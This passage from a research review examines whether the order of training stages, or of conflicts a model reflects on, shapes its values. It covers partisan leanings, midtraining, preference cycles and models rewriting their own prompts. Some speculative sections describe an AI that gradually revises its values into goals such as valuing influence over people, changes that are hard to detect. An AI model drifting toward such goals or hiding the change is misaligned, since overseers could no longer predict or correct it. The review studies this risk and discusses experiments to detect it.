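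This comparison changes more than the order, because the uneven mixture always went into the last stage, which was GRPO in one sequence and DPO in the other. An appendix allows a cleaner test. It lists 198 versions of Llama trained with all three methods on the party questions, and classifies each as leaning Republican (agreement with Democrats below 0.4), leaning Democratic (above 0.6) or neutral. Among them are 27 pairs that differ only in the order of DPO and GRPO, with each method using the same mixture in both versions. In 23 pairs, both versions ended in the same category. The other four pairs all began with an SFT stage that contained only one party's answers.

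In the clearest exception, Llama first learned only Republican answers through SFT, then went through a balanced DPO stage and a GRPO stage that rewarded only Democratic answers. It ended up leaning Democratic. When GRPO came before DPO, it ended up leaning Republican, probably because a model that never gives a Democratic answer can't be rewarded for one. GRPO directly after the all-Republican stage left the model leaning Republican with all eleven mixtures. The balanced DPO stage probably made Democratic answers just common enough for GRPO to reinforce.

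This is path dependence in the strict sense, since the same data and methods produced opposite leanings. It seems uncommon, though. The other three exceptions come from series of runs in which neighboring mixtures gave erratic results, so they may be noise.

### Training a leaning away

A developer who finds an unwanted leaning in a model will probably try to train it away. To see what works, Liu and colleagues took eleven SFT versions of Llama, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each one further with all eleven mixtures.

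Whatever Llama had learned first, a second SFT stage with a mixture somewhere between 40 and 60% Democratic brought it to equal agreement with both parties, and the same held for Qwen and OLMo. Much more of the earlier leaning remained after DPO. After all-Republican SFT, Llama went on leaning Republican until the DPO data was about 70% Democratic. When training included both DPO and GRPO, sometimes no final mixture restored balance. With GRPO last, this happened to four of the eleven versions of Llama, five of Qwen and eight of OLMo.

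The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, was also 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO. SFT's ability to erase a leaning might therefore come partly from these larger changes. The result is still useful to developers who use similar settings, but it doesn't show that SFT is inherently better at erasing leanings.

### The same leaning with a different history

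Liu and colleagues tested whether models that give the same answers after different training are equally easy to change. They took versions of Llama with a clear partisan leaning and pushed each one toward the other party's answers. The flip rate is the share of answers on the model's own side that switched to the other side. The table covers versions that went through two stages of training and ended up leaning Democratic.

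| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt attributes the opposing answer to others | Prompt orders the opposing answer | Half of the last stage's weight change undone | Further training on 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9% | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 2% | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 1% | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Versions that started out neutral were the easiest to sway with a prompt. Prompts almost never swayed versions that had switched from Republican to Democratic, but these versions often reverted to Republican when the researchers changed their weights. A fifth intervention, which edits the model's internal state as it answers, produced no consistent pattern across the three base models.

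The 59% is less striking than it looks, because the last stage made these models lean Democratic and undoing half of it should bring back some Republican answers. The further training is a fairer test, because it used new questions and left the earlier stages in place. Training on 40 opposing examples flipped 63% of the answers when DPO had reversed the Republican leaning, but 21% when a second SFT stage had reversed it, no more than for models that had leaned Democratic all along. It seems that SFT replaced the first leaning, while DPO left enough of it in the weights for a little training to bring it back.

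All the versions of each base model were trained from only three first-stage models, so a quirk in one of them could affect many results. But the relapse after further training also appeared in the other base models. Across all their sequences, the flip rate was 20% for Qwen versions that had kept a clear first leaning and 55% for those that had lost it. For OLMo, the rates were 26% and 64%.

A leaning could also pass to another model. Liu and colleagues had versions of Llama answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, covering commonsense, general knowledge and mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up their teacher's leaning in every case, although the questions had nothing to do with the surveys. The strength of the effect varied even among teachers with similar agreement scores, and was greatest after SFT and GRPO and least after SFT and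 DPO. The researchers used LoRA, so the doubt about the cat experiment applies here too.

### Which stage sets a model's values

If SFT can erase earlier leanings, it may be the stage that matters most in ordinary training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the free-form answers as supporting, opposing or neutral, and its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 92% of a sample of 100.

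The models took on the values of their SFT data early. WildChat is a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Training the smallest Llama model on it raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca is a dataset of model-written instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples supported the position in question. Training the same base model on Alpaca made its answers 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

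Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on two popular sets of human and AI preferences, using DPO, PPO and SimPO. They concluded that this stage changes values very little, which seems too strong. In their table, SimPO made answers about climate change 27 points more supportive and PPO made them 20 points more supportive, both larger shifts than Alpaca caused for immigration. The shifts from DPO were mostly about 10 points.

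The small shifts may come from the data rather than the methods. In the popular datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values and differ mainly in style. So the researchers made a new dataset in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. PPO, which penalizes departures from the model it starts with, still changed almost nothing. DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers matched the leaning from SFT, but moved the model only partway when they opposed it. Liu and colleagues also found that DPO keeps much of what came before.

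An analysis of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public versions from every stage of its training, suggests that the later stages matter more. It ranked 265 values by how strongly the model's answers expressed them. SFT and DPO both changed the ranking substantially, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed it little. SFT made the model more cautious, and DPO then made it less so. But many of the values rise and fall with how often a model refuses requests, so the results may mostly reflect changes in the model's willingness to refuse.

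*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found biases in reward models, which score answers, and traced them to pretraining, which comes before all of these stages. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". Another, which the same developer had built on Llama and trained on the same human preferences, favored variants of "Freedom". The base models already differed in this way before preference training.

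The difference also appeared in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama chat models and mostly grew with model size, so larger models don't seem to lose such leanings, at least in these two families. The result shows that the starting point matters, which is a weaker claim than path dependence. One-word answers are also very different from judgments about dilemmas.

### The same preferences with different explanations

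An early stage of training can also affect what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others (cream cheese to Brie, for example). These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. Before this training, one copy had been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America.

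The first copy generalized to a preference for affordable options in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, and the second to more pro-American positions on political questions. Models that had seen only the documents, without the conversations about cheese, showed the values less strongly. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the preferences as a consequence of the value, and mentioning the two together wasn't enough.

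This experiment is the closest in this section to the conjecture about AI values, because the same preferences developed into two different sets of values. But the two copies learned from different documents, so it doesn't show that the same documents in a different order would have this effect. The explanations also came from researchers who wanted each copy to adopt a particular value, so neither copy had to work out for itself why it liked cream cheese. Repeatedly training a model on its own judgments would let it work out more for itself, but nobody has combined that method with this experiment's design.

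The cheese result has proved fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated it with six models. For each value, they asked whether the documents had a larger effect on models that also went through the cheese training than on models that didn't:

$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{cheese only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither}),$$

where $T$ is how strongly the model expresses the value. This quantity was clearly positive in six of twelve tests, marginally so in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Their version of Llama showed a clear effect for America and none for affordability. They ran each condition only once and had to reconstruct some of the missing materials, so the failures are weaker evidence than they would be in an exact replication.

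Baines and colleagues also built a test in which the two explanations lead to different actions. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on documents about fictional AI clerks who assign crews to trading ships. The clerks follow a charter that ignores cost in one version and try to maximize profit in the other. The researchers then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which both rules lead to the same choice of crew.

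When the rules later disagreed, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time. The later examples did not favor either rule, so the difference came from the early documents. When the researchers replaced 164 of the later examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the other rule, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the other model chose profit only 46% of the time.

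An early training stage can determine how a model interprets ambiguous data, but a few clear examples in a later stage can outweigh that early training. This result also comes from the largest model in these experiments. Liu and colleagues and Bhatia and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the early documents even without conflicting examples. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed, but by only 8 when GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in settings close to those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after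 training in reasoning.

A model can retain material that no longer affects its behavior. After the 2% of conflicting examples, GLM-4.5-Air still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, but it now mostly chose the cheapest crew. With reasoning on, the Gemma model sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing the cheapest crew anyway.

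## Is this a small case of how an AI's values would settle?

In the experiments on training order, researchers decided what the model would learn and when. A more speculative worry is that an AI might revise its own values when it notices that two of them conflict and works out which should change. If the outcome depended on the order in which it met these conflicts, two copies of the same AI could end up with different goals. The order effects in today's models might be a small version of that process, or they might only resemble it.

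### How an AI's values might become simpler

Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a balance between simplicity, which favors a few broad values that give an answer in every case, and conservatism, which favors keeping the values an agent already has. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that only overall welfare ultimately matters. Someone who cares about honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only as a means, and start lying whenever a lie is useful.

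An AI could go through something similar. Suppose training leaves it valuing both emotional connections with people and a trustworthy appearance. Both are ways to influence people, so the AI might come to value influence itself. An AI that cares about obedience and ordinary human morality might instead come to value doing what people would want under ideal conditions, which sounds much safer. Ngo worries that such changes are hard to predict or detect, and that they might not happen until the AI faces a situation unlike any in its training.

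Training tends to favor simple solutions, so it might gradually merge several values into one. Alternatively, a model might reason about how to trade off two goals in a new situation, and further training might build its conclusion into the weights. Order effects could be a small case of only the second process, which begins with reasoning about a particular conflict.

Ngo accepts that the idea is very speculative, and expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative about their values than people, because large neural networks have less need to economize. Ngo makes no claim about the order of conflicts. The conjecture that order decides the outcome goes beyond Ngo's idea, and it could be false even if values do tend to become simpler.

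In *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* (2026), Tim Hua argued that current models are advanced enough for researchers to start measuring how their values would settle. Hua doesn't consider how values settle a real problem yet, but thinks models are starting to have preferences that affect their decisions and can reason about where their values lead. Hua hoped to run a project on the question through SPAR, a research program for AI alignment. No results seem to be public.

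A commenter on Hua's post suggested how stating your values could change them. In the commenter's example, someone feels bad when other people suffer, and when some animals do, and sums this up as "I don't like it when other beings feel bad". This summary is broader than the feelings it describes, and after repeating it often enough, the person starts to feel bad about shrimp, which had never bothered them. The commenter could not think of an experiment to test this. The nearest evidence comes from the agents whose notes to themselves were usually broader than the instructions behind them and changed what the agents did later. But those notes summarized a user's wishes, not the model's own verdicts.

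### Why an AI might leave its values alone

Several commenters under Ngo's post doubted that a mind would rewrite its values. One asked why an agent that cares about three things would start to care about a fourth just because it explains the other three. The agent could use the broader value as a shortcut and occasionally check it against the original three. On this view, people move from narrow values to broad ones because they forget that the broad value was a shortcut, and an ideal agent would not forget.

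Ngo replied that values often don't determine what to do when they conflict. Many people accept the switch case of the trolley problem and reject the push case, yet also think it makes no moral difference whether one acts with a lever or with one's hands. The commenter answered that such people still decide, presumably by following the stronger rule. Ngo objected that the decision then depends on the exact strength of each rule in the rare cases where they conflict. Order effects arise in these cases too, since they mostly change verdicts on close cases.

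Another commenter asked why an agent shouldn't just go with whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as people do all the time. Of the objections, this one fits the evidence on order effects best. A model that sides with whichever reason came later has no settled ranking of the two, and siding with one today doesn't settle the ranking for tomorrow. Order effects may therefore show what values look like when they have not consolidated.

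An agent could also deal with each clash between its values by adding an exception, for example that kindness beats honesty when a life is at stake. The commenter who proposed this compared it to chess, where experts' rules become more detailed and gain many exceptions. The agent's values would then grow more complicated with every conflict and would not end up as a single simple goal, though the exceptions might still depend on which cases it had met.

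Finally, a stated principle may not replace the values it describes. One commenter compared the principle to a map and the values to the territory, and predicted that people who follow the map where the two differ will feel bad about it. Models show a similar gap between what they endorse and what they choose. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' ratings of abstract values with their choices in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models generally gave less priority to broad social ideals and more to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close by. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) had models say which of ten values they would encourage in a user, then reply to that user either directly or after four steps of written reasoning. The reasoning did not make their replies match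 the values they had stated. So even if a model reasoned its way to a consistent set of principles, its choices might not follow them.

### What models do with their own contradictions

Ngo's process needs something that pushes an agent to remove contradictions. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, looked for such a push in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using Dominion, a card game in which players buy cards to build a better deck. For each of 50 random sets of six cards, the model said which card it preferred in each pair. The researchers then looked for cycles in these preferences, showed the model one, and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle.

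GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5 and chose to remove them every time, while GPT-3.5 often kept them. The researchers asked about both keeping and removing the cycle in each of three phrasings, so a habit of answering "yes" can't explain GPT-4's result.

Lucassen and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they examine them. But cards are only a means of winning, so a cycle among them is a mistake that any competent player should want to fix. A cycle among moral values is less obviously a mistake. Position effects may also have caused some of the cycles. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, and a model that always took the first card would seem to prefer each card to the other. They didn't ask which preference GPT-4 would give up, although that choice determines the final ranking.

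They considered measuring the smallest number of preferences that would have to change to remove every cycle, but dropped the idea because they thought it was too hard to compute. With six cards it is easy, because there are only 720 possible rankings to check. Anyone repeating the experiment with current models could include this measure.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave models far more freedom. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-4, could repeatedly rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each of the nine runs per model began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that it was finished. Depending on the run, Stroganov asked the model to improve itself, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked.

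Both Claude models stopped by themselves in every run. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine runs, and when Stroganov extended another to 101 rounds, it was still rewriting at the end. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its drafts and GPT-4o rejected 4%. These rates are a rough measure of what Ngo calls conservatism, and they suggest that it varies widely between models. GPT-4o's constant rewriting seems to have achieved little. In a blind comparison of answers given under older and newer versions of its prompt, swapping the order of the answers reversed the judge's preference in all 20 cases.

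The same few values, including honesty, clarity and curiosity, recurred in the prompts of all six models and survived the longest run. A model's self-description varied more often between runs. When asked to make itself happier, Grok-4 kept its name in two runs and renamed itself "Lumen" in the third. The recurrence of the same values is evidence against strong path dependence in core values, at least when training has already settled them. But the models started from the same empty prompt in every run and faced no particular conflict. Stroganov also measured the values stated in the prompts, not how the models then behaved.

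Values also seem to become more uniform from one generation of models to the next. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) plots the value profiles of Qwen models and finds that later and larger ones cluster more tightly, which it calls value crystallization. The plots compress ten dimensions into two with a method that can distort how tightly points cluster, so they are weak evidence on their own. Any such changes came from developers training new models, not from a model reflecting on its own conflicts.

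To study reflection, researchers need a good measure of a model's values before and after it. Tim Hua tested one possible measure in an interim note on another project. He used 43,960 questions from an earlier study, each an ordinary request in which two of 3,302 values conflict, and fitted a single ranking of the values for each model. On held-out questions, the ranking correctly predicted the winning value 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. Each value appears in only about 27 questions on average, which limits the accuracy. The method also assumes that preferences contain no cycles, so it would hide conflicts that reflection is supposed to remove. The note does not examine how models decide between values.

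### A preference that goes in a circle

*Do large language models rank moral values* gives an invented example of a moral cycle. An AI must choose among three military targets of equal value, each with a different kind of collateral damage. It can protect civilians from watching soldiers die (A), an ally's tanks (B) or an important religious site (C), and it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The study found a cycle among the same three principles (emotional care, loyalty and sanctity) in Llama 4's choices, averaged over severity and presentation order. Of the 35 possible groups of three principles, 11 formed cycles in those averages. Deciding each pair of principles by coin toss would produce about nine cycles on average, and the maximum for seven principles is 14.

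The usual argument against such preferences is the money pump. An agent that owns C would pay a little to swap it for B, a little more to swap B for A, and a little more to swap A for C, ending up with C again and less money. This gives the agent a reason to change something, but not necessarily its values. It could instead keep its preferences, remember its earlier trades, and refuse the last one.

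Suppose the model does remove the cycle by going through its judgments one at a time. It keeps each one that fits with those it has already accepted and drops the one that would complete the cycle.

| Order of the judgments | Dropped | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | C over A | A, B, C |
| B over C, C over A, A over B | A over B | B, C, A |
| C over A, A over B, B over C | B over C | C, A, B |

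The same three judgments can produce an agent that puts emotional care, loyalty, or sanctity first, depending on which judgment comes last, because the agent drops that one. The order of the other two doesn't matter. An agent that starts with A over B can end up with either A or C as its favorite, so the conjecture that the outcome depends on which conflict comes first is slightly wrong.

The agent could instead drop its weakest judgment. If it prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%, it drops C over A and arrives at A, B, C whatever order the comparisons come in. With more options, the agent accepts its judgments from strongest to weakest and skips any that would create a cycle, a procedure that voting theorists call ranked pairs. It still keeps the judgments it accepted earlier, but it accepts them in order of strength rather than in the order they happened to come up.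 Conflicting judgments therefore don't have to lead to path dependence, which comes from the rule used to resolve them.

Order can still affect an agent that uses this rule if it changes how strong the agent's judgments seem. In log-odds, the preferences are 2.2 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. Suppose the agent has already said it prefers C to A, and seeing that answer adds 1 to the preference's log-odds. The preference would rise to 1.41, or about 80%, so the agent would drop B over C as the weakest and finish with C, A, B. Carryover would have changed its favorite from A to C, even though the rule ignores order. The strongest preference, A over B, survives in both cases.

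Noise could also lead two copies to settle on different rankings, even if they met the conflicts in the same order. An agent that estimated its 60% and 70% preferences from ten answers each would get them the wrong way round 24% of the time.

Reflective equilibrium, a procedure that goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, is more flexible. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a person starts with considered judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and checks both against background theories about the world. When something doesn't fit, the person can revise the judgment, the principle or the interpretation of the theories, so no judgment is protected just because it came earlier.

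Qiu and colleagues connect reflective equilibrium with their own method of revisiting answers. In theory, the method's starting point eventually stops mattering, but in practice the method can get stuck. If an AI reflected this way, the effect of order on its values, if any, might therefore depend on how readily it reopened questions it had already settled.

### Which parts of the analogy hold

Order effects are a small case of how an AI's values settle only if several conditions hold. The AI must have real conflicts among its value judgments, and something must push it to remove them. It must resolve them one at a time and keep its earlier resolutions. The result must last and extend to cases beyond those that prompted it.

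Current models clearly have some real conflicts among their preferences, as Llama 4's cycles and those found by Ajayi and colleagues show. But flips concentrate in close cases, so order mostly decides matters on which the model had no strong view. Huang's work on answering habits is good evidence of this. This pattern makes the conjecture less alarming, since an AI's firmest values should rarely depend on order. It is only partly reassuring, though, because in the cycle a shift in one weak preference changed which value came out on top, although the strongest preference never moved.

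Most studies of order effects can't show whether models have a push to remove contradictions. Armstrong turned the models' reasoning off and allowed only one-word answers, and the study of moral rankings read the probabilities before the model had written anything. Under these conditions, a model has no chance to notice a contradiction, let alone resolve it, so the results don't count against such a push. The evidence for one is GPT-4's willingness to remove cycles among cards, which is weak support for a claim about moral values.

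The best support for the comparison is that models tend to repeat a verdict they can see. In Huang and Zhang's study, when models had given a moral verdict they usually reject, they mostly repeated it when asked again. This is fairly strong evidence about repeated questions, but an AI settling its values has to carry a verdict over to *different* questions. In Armstrong's study, a first "yes" made the next "yes" more likely for some pairs of questions and less likely for others, and in one model a change of instructions reversed the direction for most pairs. It can be consistent for one "yes" to make another less likely when the two answers compete, but a reversal that depends on the instructions can't be the model applying a settled view. This is strong evidence that the carryover measured so far isn't a model's values settling, although the models were small and few of the questions were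 moral.

Models also tend to favor the later reason when a user gives reasons in separate messages, which is the opposite of holding on to an earlier resolution. If an agent always went with its newest judgment, its values would still depend on order, but they would never settle, because each new conflict could overturn the previous resolution.

An AI that considers all its conflicts at once might not be affected by the order in which it met them. This is plausible for current models, since Hua notes that the names of some 3,000 values fit easily into the context. In one study, models that saw five escalating dilemmas together tended to apply a single principle to all of them, but the researchers didn't check whether shuffling the dilemmas changed the principle. Any list of conflicts also has an order, so position effects could come back unless the AI shuffled the list and compared the results.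 Nobody can list in advance the conflicts an AI will meet over years of use, so it would have to reopen old resolutions when new conflicts arrived. Otherwise it would still be settling them one at a time. This possibility is a serious objection to the premise, but researchers have hardly tested it.

The effect of earlier answers can't outlast a conversation with a chatbot that has no memory, because the software discards the context when the chat ends. It can last in agents that save notes, since a single harmless session changed what such agents did later. Training can make a leaning last much longer, even when nobody intends it. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data shifted the positions models took on contested topics. But developers choose the order of training, and swapping two stages rarely changed the final leaning in Liu and colleagues' versions of Llama. There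 is good evidence that training can preserve a leaning, but only modest evidence that the order of training decides which leaning it preserves.

Loops in which a model trains on its own answers come closest to a model changing its own values. *Value Dynamics*, the project on gambling and insecure code, used mathematics from population genetics, the study of how gene variants spread or die out. In a small population, a variant can take over by luck alone. With noise added, the project's equations reproduced the direction, pace and spread of the models' behavior. Two copies of a model could therefore end up with opposite values through chance in the early rounds, so researchers would have to rule out chance before attributing such a split to the order of the conflicts.

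No one has shown that a verdict whose direction depended on order spreads to a model's wider values. There is weak support from an experiment in which the same training examples about cheese led to different wider values when the model had first read different explanations of them. But researchers supplied those explanations, and in a later experiment with a larger model, a few clear counterexamples outweighed most of what the early documents had taught.

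An experiment could test most of these premises together. Researchers would find a model with a stable cycle among three moral principles, using cases where it clearly favors the same side in both presentation orders. They would show the model its three judgments one at a time, in each of the table's three sequences, and ask it to resolve any contradiction in its own words. In another condition, it would see all three at once, in shuffled order. The model would save its conclusion, and the researchers would load that conclusion into a new conversation and test the model on new dilemmas involving the same principles. If a sequence raised the share of runs in which a given principle came out first from one third to two thirds, about 30 runs per sequence would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The researchers could then train copies of the model on the conclusions from each sequence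 and see whether the difference survived without the saved text.
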